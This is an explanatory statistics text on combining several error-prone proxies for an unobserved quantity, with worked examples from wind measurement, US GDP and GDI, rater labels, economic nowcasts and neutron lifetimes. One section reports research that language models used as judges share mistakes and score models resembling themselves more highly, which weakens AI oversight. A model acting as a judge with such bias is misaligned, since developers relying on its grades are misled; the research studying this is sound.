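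Identification is the question of whether unlimited data, together with the assumptions, would determine a single answer. Here they would not, because the data provide only two variances and a covariance, and three numbers cannot determine five unknowns. More readings would only make the estimates of those three numbers more precise.

Assumptions can supply the missing information. If the errors are independent, the squared correlation between A and B equals the share of A's variance due to θ multiplied by the share of B's. In the example this is 0.67 × 0.50 = 0.33. An analyst who learned A's share from other research could then calculate B's. If the errors are independent and both proxies are on the same scale, their covariance equals the variance of θ, and she can subtract it from each proxy's variance to get that proxy's error variance. Two thermometers marked in Celsius probably have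 the same scale, but two questionnaires probably don't.

### How a third proxy helps

Now add proxy C, and measure θ in the units of A, so that A has a scale of 1. Write V for the variance of θ. If the errors are independent of θ and of one another, only θ contributes to the covariances:

Cov(A,B) = λ_B V

Cov(A,C) = λ_C V

Cov(B,C) = λ_B λ_C V

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels both scales and leaves V. The rest of A's variance is error:

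error variance of A = Var(A) − Cov(A,B) × Cov(A,C) / Cov(B,C)

Swapping the letters gives the formulas for B and C. In the running example every covariance is 1, so the error variances are 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, 2 − 1 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2. These are the correct values, found without observing θ.

Three proxies provide three variances and three covariances. These are just enough to solve for the model's six unknowns (V, two scales and three error variances), so they cannot also be used to test whether the errors are independent.

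If the errors in A and B instead have a covariance of 0.4, the covariance between A and B rises from 1 to 1.4, and nothing else changes.

| Proxy | True error variance | Calculation | Estimated error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.5 − 1.4 × 1/1 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 2 − 1.4 × 1/1 | 0.6 |
| C | 2 | 3 − 1 × 1/1.4 | 2.29 |

The two proxies with correlated errors now look accurate, and the independent one looks worse than it is. The formula treats everything A and B have in common as θ, so it estimates the variance of θ as 1.4 instead of 1.

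If the analyst weights each proxy by the inverse of its estimated error variance, C gets 4% of the weight when it should get 20%. She will report an error variance of 0.08 for the composite, but the true figure is 0.45. The composite is barely better than A alone, and her reported standard error is less than half the true one.

Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result, which is a sign that an assumption may be wrong. If the shared covariance were 0.6, for example, A's estimated error variance would be −0.1. Small samples can also produce negative estimates by chance, so the analyst should check the sample size before concluding that the assumptions are wrong.

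A fourth proxy makes a test possible. Call it D, and suppose that its error is independent of the others. If all four errors were independent, these three products would be equal:

Cov(A,B) × Cov(C,D), Cov(A,C) × Cov(B,D), Cov(A,D) × Cov(B,C)

With D on the same scale as the others, the products are 1.4, 1 and 1, so some of the errors must be related. A shared error between A and B would raise only the first product, but so would one between C and D. The analyst has to use what she knows about how people produced the readings to decide which pair is more likely to share an error. If she correctly suspects A and B, she can apply the formula to A, C and D to get A's true error variance of 0.5.

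### Wind, measured three ways

Earth scientists call the three-proxy method triple collocation, where "collocation" means matching readings for the same place and time. The Dutch meteorologist Ad Stoffelen introduced it in 1998 to estimate errors in measurements of wind over the sea. He compared readings from buoys, a satellite radar and a weather forecasting model. Researchers have since used the method for other quantities, including soil moisture.

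The three sources work very differently, which makes independent errors more plausible, but their errors can still be related. If forecasters feed the satellite's readings into their model, the satellite's errors can carry over into the forecast. The sources also measure slightly different things. A buoy records the wind at one point, while a forecast describes an average over a large area. If the satellite picks up some of the local gusts that the buoy records and the forecast misses, those gusts are an error shared by the satellite and the buoy when θ is the area average, but part of the true value when θ is the local wind. The scientist therefore has to specify θ before she can decide which differences between the sources are errors, and which sources those errors belong to.

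### Measuring American output twice

Every dollar spent on a final product becomes income for somebody else. Statisticians can therefore measure a country's output by adding up spending, which gives gross domestic product (GDP), or by adding up wages, profits and other incomes, which gives gross domestic income (GDI). The two totals should be equal, but the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) gets different answers because its sources are incomplete and contain errors.

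*Improving GDP Measurement* (Aruoba, Diebold and colleagues, 2014) treats the true growth of output as a latent quantity and the official growth rates of GDP and GDI as proxies for it. The two quarterly rates had a correlation of 0.85 between 1960 and 2011, but in the third quarter of 2007, shortly before a severe recession, GDP grew strongly while GDI fell.

Both proxies are growth rates, so it is reasonable to give them the same scale. If their errors were also independent, each proxy's error variance would be its total variance minus the covariance between the two proxies. The standard deviations were 3.49 for GDP growth and 3.40 for GDI growth, and the correlation was 0.85, so the covariance was 0.85 × 3.49 × 3.40 = 10.1. The error variances would then be about 2.1 for GDP and 1.5 for GDI.

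However, GDP and GDI share about 25% of their source data. Much of the overlap is in areas that BEA finds especially hard to measure, such as financial services, housing and government output. BEA also uses the same price index to adjust both for inflation. And the gap between GDP and GDI tends to move with the business cycle, which suggests that the errors are related to growth itself.

Aruoba and colleagues therefore allowed the errors to correlate with each other and with true growth. They assumed that growth in one quarter depends on growth in the quarter before:

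growth this quarter = μ(1 − ρ) + ρ × growth last quarter + shock

Here μ is average growth, and ρ measures persistence, or how much of an unusually good or bad quarter carries over to the next. The shock and the two measurement errors have three variances and three covariances, all unknown. The data supply only five conditions to determine these six unknowns. Three come from how the two measures vary together within a quarter, and two from how one quarter's readings relate to the next quarter's.

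The conditions leave the variance of true growth undetermined. If it rises by 1, each error's covariance with growth falls by 1, and both error variances and the covariance between the errors rise by 1, the conditions still hold. The variance of measured GDP growth is the variance of true growth, plus twice its covariance with the error, plus the variance of the error, so it changes by 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The other four conditions don't change either. The economy may therefore be volatile, with errors that hide some of the swings, or calmer, with errors that add swings of their own.

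### Two ways to supply the missing condition

One remedy is to assume a value for the ratio of the variance of true growth to the variance of measured GDP growth. Aruoba and colleagues chose 0.80 because they thought a value a little below 1 was most natural, given that errors usually add variation. This judgement can hardly be tested against the data, since the model fitted almost equally well at every ratio they tried from 0.75 to 1.15.

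The other remedy is to add a third proxy, the change in the unemployment rate. Its errors are less likely to be related to those in GDP and GDI, because the unemployment rate comes from a different agency's survey of households and needs no adjustment for inflation. A business that pays no tax, for example, may be missing from the lists used for business surveys, but its workers can still appear in a household survey. Most other economic statistics would be unsuitable because they come from surveys of businesses, and BEA uses many of these surveys to calculate GDP and GDI.

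With unemployment included, the estimated ratio is about 0.82, which Aruoba and colleagues took as support for their choice of 0.80. The agreement is useful because the two approaches rely on different assumptions, but the 0.82 is only as reliable as the assumption that unemployment's errors are unrelated to the others.

| Assumption | Error variance of GDP | Error variance of GDI | Covariance of the errors | Persistence (ρ) |
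|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 2.32 | 1.68 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Errors related to each other only | 3.86 | 2.70 | 1.43 | 0.62 |
| Variance ratio fixed at 0.80 | 3.90 | 2.36 | 1.29 | 0.57 |
| Unemployment added | 4.57 | 3.07 | 1.95 | 0.58 |

As with A and B, both measures look more accurate when the model assumes independent errors than when it allows shared ones. GDI has the smaller error in every row, although most people quote GDP.

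The estimates of persistence are much higher than the 0.33 that comes from GDP growth alone. Random errors make growth look less persistent than it is, because errors in one quarter are unrelated to those in the next. With a persistence of 0.6, a quarter in which growth is one percentage point above expectations raises the forecast for the next quarter by 0.6 points and the one after by 0.36. With a persistence of 0.3, the figures are 0.3 and 0.09. The difference matters for forecasting the course of a recession, because the eventual effect on the level of output is 2.5 times the initial surprise when persistence is 0.6 and 1.4 times when it is 0.3.

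This conclusion depends little on the ratio that the data can't determine, but it does assume that measurement errors don't carry over from quarter to quarter. The gap between GDP and GDI shows almost no carry-over, which is reassuring, but an error common to both measures cancels out of the gap. If such errors last for several quarters, they may account for some of the apparent persistence of growth.

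### Blending the two measures

Aruoba and colleagues estimated growth in a given quarter with the Kalman filter, which predicts the next value of a hidden quantity and corrects the prediction when new readings arrive. In their model with the 0.80 ratio, the correction is 0.23 times the surprise in GDP (reported growth minus predicted growth) plus 0.59 times the surprise in GDI. Suppose the model predicts 2% growth for both, but reported growth is 3% for GDP and 4% for GDI. The estimate of true growth is 2 + 0.23 × 1 + 0.59 × 2 = 3.4%.

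For past quarters, the procedure also uses later readings. The simple weighted average closest to the resulting series is 29% GDP and 71% GDI.

The Philadelphia Fed, one of the regional banks in the US central banking system, has used this approach to publish its GDPplus series since November 2013. The bank acknowledges that different assumptions about the errors produce different estimates. BEA publishes a simpler alternative, the plain average of GDP and GDI, which is available on FRED as *Real Average of GDP and GDI*.

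GDPplus is less helpful for judging the current economy. Much of GDI depends on tax returns, which take time to file and process, and early GDI figures may be worse than early GDP figures. Aruoba and colleagues did not expect their blend to improve much on GDP for the most recent four quarters. GDI also arrives later because it requires an estimate of corporate profits, as Batten (2026) explains in *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged*.

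The table gives growth at annual rates, as of the release dates shown.

| Quarter | GDP | GDI | Average | Date of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% | April 9, 2026 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 1.5% | April 9, 2026 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.1% | 1.2% | 1.7% | June 25, 2026 |
| Q2 2026 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.2% | November 25, 2026 |
| Q3 2026 | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% | November 25, 2026 |

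The 2025 figures come from BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). The latest GDP figures are in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The GDI figures and averages from the same date are in The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026).

Published figures for the first quarter of 2026 conflict. CTASC's copy of BEA's June release, *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), gives an average of 1.7%. Econbrowser's *Four Measures of Output* (2026) cites the same release but gives 1.4% for the average and 1.6% for GDP. The 1.6% matches BEA's May estimate, so Econbrowser probably used the older data. In September BEA raised GDP growth for that quarter to 2.5%, so both averages are out of date.

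The choice of measure mattered a lot in the last quarter of 2025, when growth was close to zero measured by GDP but moderate measured by GDI. Giving GDP a weight of 29% and GDI a weight of 71% produces a growth estimate of 2.0%. This is only a rough approximation of the full method's result, because that method also uses the quarters before and after.

GDI does not reliably predict how BEA will revise GDP. In August 2026, BEA estimated second-quarter growth at 1.5% using GDP and 2.2% using GDI, and a month later it raised the GDP figure to 2.2%. But in June it had estimated first-quarter growth at 2.1% using GDP and 1.2% using GDI, and it later revised the GDP figure further from that GDI figure.

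Close agreement between two measures is also weaker evidence than it seems. In November BEA raised GDP growth for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because of revised software prices. The Rio Times noted that GDI growth was close, at 4.4%. But BEA uses GDP prices to adjust GDI for inflation, so lower software prices raise both measures, and any error in those prices affects both.

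The same thing may have happened a year earlier. A government shutdown prevented officials from collecting consumer prices in October 2025, and BEA filled the gap with an average of the September and November price indexes. Any error in that average would affect GDP and GDI alike, so comparing them could not reveal it.

### Raters of unknown accuracy

Many proxies are categories rather than numbers, such as a reader's label of a comment as toxic or harmless. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how accurate raters are when nobody knows the right answers. Their example was a group of anaesthetists assessing whether patients were fit for a general anaesthetic.

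Suppose three people label ten comments.

| Comments | Ines | Joe | Maya | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| 4, 5 | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| 6 | toxic | harmless | toxic | toxic |
| 7 | harmless | toxic | harmless | harmless |
| 8 | toxic | toxic | harmless | toxic |
| 9 | harmless | harmless | toxic | harmless |
| 10 | toxic | harmless | harmless | harmless |

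To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that half of all comments are toxic and that each rater is equally accurate on toxic and harmless ones. The method begins by treating the majority's answers as correct. Ines agrees with the majority on nine comments and the others agree on eight each, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8.

The next step uses these accuracies to reconsider each comment. Only Ines called comment 10 toxic. The odds that she is right are

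(0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.2/0.8) = 9/16

which is a probability of 0.36. The majority is still more likely to be right, but no longer certain to be. For comments 6 to 9, where Ines sided with the majority, the probability that the majority is right is 0.90. For the first five, where everyone agreed, it is 0.993.

The method then scores the raters again, using these probabilities instead of a fixed set of answers. Ines's expected number of correct labels is 5 × 0.993 + 4 × 0.90 + 0.36 = 8.9 out of ten, so her estimated accuracy becomes 0.89. Joe's and Maya's each fall to 0.76. The two steps repeat until the figures settle.

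| Stage | Ines's accuracy | Joe's and Maya's accuracy | Probability that comment 10 is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| After one round | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| After two rounds | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| After three rounds | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Final | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The method's final answer for comment 10 differs from the majority's. Ines agrees with each of the other two raters on seven comments, while they agree with each other on only six. If the raters make mistakes independently, the best explanation is that Ines is usually right and the other two make different mistakes.

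The three-proxy formula gives the same answer. For each pair, it uses the share of comments they agree on minus the share they disagree on, which is 0.4 for Ines and Joe, 0.4 for Ines and Maya, and 0.2 for Joe and Maya. Then 0.4 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.8, whose square root is 0.89, so Ines's accuracy is (1 + 0.89)/2 = 0.95.

Dawid and Skene's full method also estimates how common each category is and gives each rater a separate error rate for each category. Separate rates matter for a rater who calls nearly everything harmless, because he will be right about almost all the harmless comments and wrong about almost all the toxic ones. In practice, estimating all this takes far more than ten comments. In this example, a single label on comment 10 determines much of the result.

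The labels also fit a solution in which the toxic and harmless comments are swapped and the raters are usually wrong. An accuracy of 5% for Ines and 28% for the other two would fit the table equally well. Starting from the majority vote leads to the more sensible solution, but this assumes that most raters do better than chance.

Shared mistakes distort the estimates here just as they do with numerical proxies. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time. Two others are each right 80% of the time but make most of their mistakes on the same comments, so both are wrong on 15% of all comments. With plenty of data, the simplified method would estimate the best rater's accuracy at 77% and that of the other two at 95%.

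### Language models as judges

Developers often ask language models to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. They can use several models as judges to cancel out individual mistakes, and weight the judges with Dawid and Skene's method, but both steps depend on the judges making different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would match 33% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

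Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since people also tend to fall for the same tempting wrong answer. Whatever the cause, models used as judges can all give good marks to the same convincing but bad answer.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. A developer who replaces her judges with more capable ones may therefore get fewer mistakes from each but less benefit from combining them.

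Suppose three judges each grade 80% of answers correctly. All three are wrong on the same 15% of answers, and on the rest each occasionally makes its own mistakes.

| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 90% | 84% |
| Answers on which all three agree | 52% | 86% |
| Accuracy that the simplified method estimates for each judge | 80% | 95% |

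When the judges share mistakes, they agree far more often and their estimated accuracies are very high, but their majority vote is less accurate. Adding more judges who misjudge the same answers could not raise the vote's accuracy above 85%.

A small set of carefully checked answers would expose the problem. If the developer has experts check 100 randomly chosen answers and a judge got 80 of them right, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's accuracy runs from roughly 72% to 88%, which excludes the estimated accuracy of 95%. The experts will make mistakes too, but probably not the same ones as the models.

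She doesn't need experts for some tasks. She can run a computer program to see whether it works, or insert a known mistake into a correct proof and see whether the judges notice. These checks cover only the kinds of error she can test for or thinks to insert, but like the unemployment survey, they provide evidence from a different source than the judges' opinions.

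## Deciding what to believe when proxies conflict

Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity, θ, and read 0 and 6. Each has an error variance of 1, and the analyst knows nothing else about θ. The usual model, with independent normal errors, gives an estimate of 3 with a variance of 0.5 (a standard error of 0.71). The 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 4.4 and contains neither reading. Readings of 3 and 3 would have produced the same estimate and the same standard error, because the variance of the estimate depends only on the error variances.

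### Testing whether the readings are consistent

Before she averages the readings, the analyst can test whether they could plausibly have come from her model. She adds up their squared distances from the combined estimate, each divided by its error variance:

χ² = Σ (reading − combined estimate)² / error variance

Here χ² (chi-squared) is 9 + 9 = 18. If the model is right, χ² averages one less than the number of readings, a figure called the degrees of freedom. With two readings there is one degree of freedom, and χ² exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time and 18 about once in 45,000 times.

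When two proxies differ by much more than their stated errors would explain, something in the model is probably wrong. The stated errors may be too small, one of the instruments may be broken, or the two proxies may measure different things. Comparing the difference with the stated errors can't distinguish between these explanations, each of which calls for a different response. It also can't detect errors that both proxies share.

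### Enlarging the errors

In 1932 the American physicist Raymond Birge proposed comparing the scatter of the readings with the scatter that their stated errors predict. The Birge ratio is the square root of χ² divided by its degrees of freedom, here √18 = 4.24. Multiplying the standard error of 0.71 by this ratio gives 3.0, so the combined estimate becomes 3 ± 3.0.

This assumes that everyone understated their errors by the same factor. That is reasonable when several careful laboratories have each overlooked a few small sources of error. It is a poor assumption when one instrument has failed, because it increases the good instrument's error by the same factor as the bad one's and leaves the estimate at 3.

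With two equally precise readings, the enlarged standard error is always half the gap between them, regardless of their stated errors. A single gap is also very little evidence about the size of the errors. Allowing for this with the t distribution gives a 95% interval from −35 to 41.

The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements in particle physics, routinely enlarges errors in this way. But when the measurements disagree very strongly, it may decline to use their average.

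### Allowing for occasional large errors

The normal model chooses 3 because it treats large errors as almost impossible. Under that model, two errors of 3 are about 8,100 times as likely as one error of 0 and one of 6. A distribution with heavier tails gives large errors more probability. One example is the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, scaled to have a variance of 1, whose density is proportional to

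(1 + e²/2)^(−5/2)

With these errors, the order reverses, and errors of 0 and 6 are 3.2 times as likely as two errors of 3.

The posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each value of θ given the readings, then has two peaks, at 0.35 and 5.65. The probability that θ lies between 2 and 4 is 13%, compared with 84% under the normal model. The mean is still 3, but it is now a poor summary. There are two peaks only when the readings differ by more than 2.8. Closer readings give a single peak halfway between them, so the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance what counts as a conflict.

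The answer changes again if only one source has heavy tails. Suppose the instrument that read 0 has normal errors and the one that read 6 has heavy-tailed errors. The estimate is then 0.9 ± 1.1. The heavy-tailed instrument's reading counts for less as it becomes more extreme. If it had read 20 instead of 6, the estimate would have been about 0.25, whereas the normal model would have given 10.

In 1973 Philip Dawid, whose method for rating raters appears above, worked out when a single reading, combined with a prior belief, would eventually lose all influence as it became more extreme. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan developed the theory further and extended it to groups of sources. In a severe conflict, the posterior follows the source with lighter tails.

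The analyst has to choose the tails, though, and she can hardly do so from two readings. If she gives one source lighter tails, she decides in advance to believe that source when the two conflict. That is sensible if she knows that only the other source occasionally fails badly. Otherwise, it is more honest to report both peaks.

### Asking whether an instrument is broken

A heavy-tailed distribution does not explain where large errors come from. The analyst can instead model a fault directly. Suppose each instrument has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the other, and that a broken instrument has an error variance of 100 instead of 1. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities after readings of 0 and 6:

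| Possibility | Before the readings | After the readings | Estimate of θ if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 90.25% | 1% | 3 ± 0.7 |
| Only the one that read 6 is broken | 4.75% | 49% | 0.06 ± 1.0 |
| Only the one that read 0 is broken | 4.75% | 49% | 5.94 ± 1.0 |
| Both are broken | 0.25% | 2% | 3 ± 7.1 |

The analyst can now be fairly sure that exactly one instrument is broken, but she doesn't know which. Maintenance records would help her decide. If they show that the instrument that read 0 breaks only 1% of the time, the probability that only the other one is broken rises to 82%. An advantage of this model is that people can investigate its assumptions, such as how often a type of sensor fails.

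### Two quantities, or a range

Both instruments may be working properly but measuring different things. The analyst should then report 0 ± 1 for one quantity and 6 ± 1 for the other, rather than average them.

Physicists have considered whether two conflicting measurements of the neutron's lifetime could both be right. Outside an atomic nucleus, a neutron decays after about a quarter of an hour on average. Some experiments trap neutrons in a bottle and count how many remain, which gives an average lifetime of about 878 seconds. Others pass a beam of neutrons through a detector and count the protons produced by their decays. The most precise beam experiment, published in 2013, gave about 888 seconds. Both results could be right if about 1% of neutrons decayed without producing a proton, because the beam method would miss those decays while the bottle method would include them. Searches have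 so far found no such decays, and an unnoticed fault in one of the methods remains a plausible explanation.

An analyst who cannot choose between these accounts can report a range. If she assumes only that at least one instrument works, she can join the two 95% intervals and report −2 to 8. This range is wide, but it reflects the conflict, and it is often enough to make a decision. If she would act the same way for any value below 10, for example, she doesn't need to resolve the disagreement.

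When the decision depends on which proxy is right, a compromise between them may be the worst choice. Suppose a patient needs either a low dose or a high one, and two tests disagree about which. A medium dose could be harmful if he needs the low one and useless if he needs the high one. Another test would help more than a better way of averaging the first two.

### Adding a third reading

Now suppose that a third instrument, also with an error variance of 1, reads 0.5. The figures after ± are standard errors.

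| Response | With readings of 0 and 6 | After adding 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the normal model | 3 ± 0.71 | 2.2 ± 0.58 |
| Enlarge all the errors (Birge ratio) | 3 ± 3.0 | 2.2 ± 1.9 |
| Allow heavy tails for every instrument | Peaks at 0.35 and 5.65 | 0.55 ± 0.66 |
| Model broken instruments | Near 0 or near 6, with even odds | 0.3 ± 0.7 if only the instrument that read 6 is broken (97% probability) |
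| Treat them as two quantities | 0 ± 1 and 6 ± 1 | 0.25 ± 0.71 and 6 ± 1 |
| Report a range | −2 to 8 | −2 to 8, or −1.5 to 2 if most instruments work |

The normal model's uncertainty shrinks even though the conflict is slightly worse, with a χ² of 22.2 on two degrees of freedom. Its estimate of 2.2 is still far from every reading. The Birge ratio method gives the same estimate with a larger error. The results of the heavy-tailed and broken-instrument models change most, because both models can now give less weight to the reading of 6. In O'Hagan's theory, sources that agree combine their influence, so two of them outweigh one when all have equally heavy tails.

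All this assumes that the third instrument's errors are independent. If it has the same design as the instrument that read 0, and any fault in that design would shift both readings by the same amount, the two designs remain about equally likely to be at fault.

### When agreement is evidence

People often trust a result more when unrelated methods lead to it. In 1913 the French physicist Jean Perrin listed about a dozen ways of estimating how many molecules there are in a mole, a standard amount of a substance. They used phenomena as different as the jiggling of particles in water, the colour of the sky and radioactive decay, and most gave a figure between 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. If molecules didn't exist, it would be a remarkable coincidence for such different methods to give such similar results.

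The argument depends on how likely the methods would be to agree if they were wrong. Suppose a broken instrument is equally likely to give any value between −10 and 10. Two broken instruments would then agree to within 0.5 about 5% of the time, while two working ones with an error variance of 1 would do so 28% of the time. Agreement multiplies the odds that both work, relative to both being broken, by 5.6. The effect is smaller if there are only a few possible wrong answers, because coincidences are then common. It disappears if the instruments would break in the same way, since they would agree whether or not they worked.

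The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that evidence from two different instruments does not always confirm a hypothesis more than repeated evidence from one.

Suppose a householder thinks there is a 50% chance that her water contains lead, and she has some testing kits. Each kit has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it is always right. An unreliable kit gives a positive result 20% of the time, independently on each test, whether or not the water contains lead. Two positive results from one kit raise the probability of lead to 88%. One positive result from each of two independent kits raises it to only 84%.

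An unreliable kit gives two positive results in a row only 4% of the time, so a second positive result from the same kit raises the probability that it is reliable from 20% to 76%. With two kits, the householder learns less about either of them.

Let q be the probability that a kit is reliable and f the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive result. In this version of the problem, repeating the test with one kit is better when

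f < (1 − 2q) / (2(1 − q))

With q = 0.2, the limit is 0.375. The condition cannot hold when q is 0.5 or more. For example, if each kit has a 60% chance of being reliable, one kit gives 97% and two give 99%.

The result also requires the faults to vary from one test to the next. Suppose an unreliable kit gives the same result every time, perhaps because its chemicals react to iron as well as lead. A second positive result from that kit then adds nothing, and the probability of lead stays at 69%. Positive results from two kits with independent faults still raise it to 84%. Persistent faults are the usual worry with proxies, as with the mathematics tests that partly measured reading, so it is normally better to look for a different kind of evidence. Bovens and Hartmann's result matters mainly when the analyst doubts her instruments and expects their faults to vary between tests.

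### Two estimates of American growth

A nowcast estimates economic growth in the current quarter before the official figure appears. Econbrowser's *Nowcasts of GDP Diverge* reported that in mid-May 2026, the Atlanta Federal Reserve's GDPNow model put second-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4%, while the St. Louis Fed's model put it at 0.8%.

GDPNow forecasts 13 components of GDP, using monthly data where they exist, and combines the forecasts by the method BEA uses for the official accounts (Higgins 2014). A statistical model fills in months that have no data yet.

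The St. Louis nowcast starts from the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts, and estimates its likely error. Grover, Kliesen and McCracken (2016), in *A Macroeconomic News Index for Constructing Nowcasts*, describe how the nowcast uses surprises in 68 data releases each quarter. If retail sales are expected to rise by 0.5% but fall by 0.5%, the surprise is −1 percentage point. The model weights each surprise by how well similar surprises have predicted the consensus's past errors, then adds the predicted error to the consensus.

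Some of the weights look odd. In the version Grover and colleagues published, unexpectedly high consumer confidence lowered the nowcast if it came in the first month of data but raised it in the second and third. Some of this is probably chance, because they estimated 68 weights from fewer than 100 quarters, although their method is less prone to chance results than an ordinary regression.

Both nowcasts estimated official GDP growth, so different definitions cannot explain the gap. Timing explains little of it. *Atlanta Fed GDPNow growth estimate 3.7%* (investingLive, 2026) reports GDPNow at 3.7% on May 5, and *The Atlanta Fed GDPN estimate for Q2 growth comes in at 3.8%* (investingLive, 2026) reports it at 4.3% on May 21 and 3.8% on May 28. These changes are small compared with the 3.2-point gap. Both models also use some of the same monthly releases, including retail sales and foreign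 trade, so much of the disagreement must have come from how they used the data.

A consistency test requires the size of each nowcast's error, and the St. Louis model's recent errors had been large. The St. Louis Fed lists its final nowcasts for the last three quarters of 2025 as 1.7%, 0.4% and −0.2%. BEA later estimated growth at 3.8%, 4.4% and 0.5% (the first two figures are from *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate), GDP by Industry*, 2026). The nowcasts were therefore too low by 2.1, 4.0 and 0.7 points, a root-mean-square error of 2.6. Even if GDPNow had been exactly right, χ² would have been (3.2/2.6)² = 1.5, well below 3.84. Three quarters can't establish the size of the error precisely, especially since a government shutdown disrupted some of the data. But the two nowcasts seriously conflicted only if we assume both were much more accurate than that.

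GDPNow was not precise either. Its final nowcast for the first quarter of 2026 had been 1.2%, and BEA's first estimate was 2.0%.

| Official estimate of second-quarter growth | GDPNow's 4% | St. Louis Fed's 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (July and August) | 2.5 too high | 0.7 too low |
| 2.2% (September) | 1.8 too high | 1.4 too low |

The lower nowcast looked clearly more accurate when BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) appeared on July 30, but it was only slightly closer after the September revision. Revisions can be far larger than this one. Grover and colleagues recount that BEA first reported growth of 0.1% for the first quarter of 2014, then revised it to −1.0% and again to −2.9%, before raising it to −2.1% in July 2014.

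GDPNow overestimated total growth even though it underestimated growth in private demand, which is consumer spending plus private fixed investment. Economists sometimes call this core GDP, and it makes up a little under nine-tenths of the total. In May GDPNow estimated core GDP growth at 3.1%, while a survey of professional forecasters implied 2.1%. The official figure was 4.2% in August, and BEA raised it to 4.6% in September.

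GDPNow's error must have come from the other components (trade, inventories and government spending). Its figures imply that these would add about 1.3 points to growth, but in BEA's August estimate they subtracted about 2.1. Batten attributes 1.1 points of that loss to trade, as imports surged, and 0.7 to shrinking inventories. In mid-May, trade data were available only through March, before the quarter began. GDPNow was a better guide than the forecasters' survey to how strongly American households and firms were spending, even though its headline figure was further from the official one than the St. Louis nowcast.

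The plain average of the two nowcasts was 2.4%, which was closer to both official figures than GDPNow was, and very close to the September one. With equal errors, the Birge ratio would have given 2.4 ± 1.6. *Nowcast Points to Steady US Growth in Q2* (2026) reported on May 11 that the median of several nowcasts was a little over 2%, which also suggested that the truth lay between the two. A third reading in the middle suggests moderate errors in both sources, whereas the invented reading of 0.5 suggested a large error in one. But this median may have included one or both of the conflicting nowcasts, and the average was accurate here partly because the two errors happened to have opposite signs.

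Waiting would also have helped, because by June 26 GDPNow had fallen to 2.5% and the nowcasts had moved closer together, according to Econbrowser's *Nowcasts/Forecasts of GDP*.

### What to check, and in what order

It is best to look for the cause of a conflict before choosing a model to resolve it, because a better model of the errors won't help if the readings describe different things. The two official surveys of American employment, which often disagree, illustrate most of the checks for a cause.

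1. Definitions come first, because different definitions can make the conflict disappear. One employment survey asks households and counts people with work, while the other asks employers and counts jobs. A woman who takes a second job raises only the employers' figure. Scores for one AI model can differ for the same reason, when benchmarks test different skills.

2. Readings from different dates may both be right. The two employment surveys both refer to the part of the month that includes the 12th, so timing seldom explains their disagreements, but revisions can. An analyst should compare figures published at about the same time, since an early estimate and a heavily revised one contain different errors.

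3. The readings may cover different populations. The employers' survey omits farm workers and the self-employed, whom the household survey includes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a version of the household figure that it adjusts to the employers' definition and coverage. Any gap that remains after this adjustment needs another explanation.

4. Two readings that use the same source count as less than two. If three reports support one figure and a single report supports another, the analyst should find out whether the three copied from one another or, like GDP and GDI, share some of their data. She should do this before she takes a majority vote or applies a heavy-tailed model, because both favour the larger group.

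5. An instrument may have a fault. She can look at its past errors, measure something whose value she already knows, or swap the instruments and see whether the discrepancy moves with them. For a survey, she can look for a sudden fall in the response rate or a change in the wording of a question.

6. Only then should she change the model. Enlarging all the errors suits sources that are similar and probably all somewhat overconfident. Heavy tails or a broken-instrument model suit sources that are usually accurate and occasionally very wrong. If these give different answers and she has no evidence for choosing between them, she should report both answers, along with the assumption behind each.

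## Using proxies in regressions and experiments

A regression estimates how much an outcome changes when one explanatory variable changes and the others stay the same. If one of the explanatory variables is θ, the analyst has to use a proxy or a composite in its place. The error in that substitute biases its own coefficient and often the coefficients of perfectly measured variables, so even a composite that estimates θ very well can lead to wrong conclusions.

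### Attenuation

Suppose an outcome y equals θ, so the true slope is 1. In a regression with one explanatory variable, the estimated slope is that variable's covariance with the outcome divided by its variance. Proxy B has a covariance of 1 with y and a variance of 2, so its slope is 0.5. Statisticians call this shrinkage towards zero "attenuation". It happens because people with high readings on B tend to have upward errors, so their outcomes are lower than their readings suggest.

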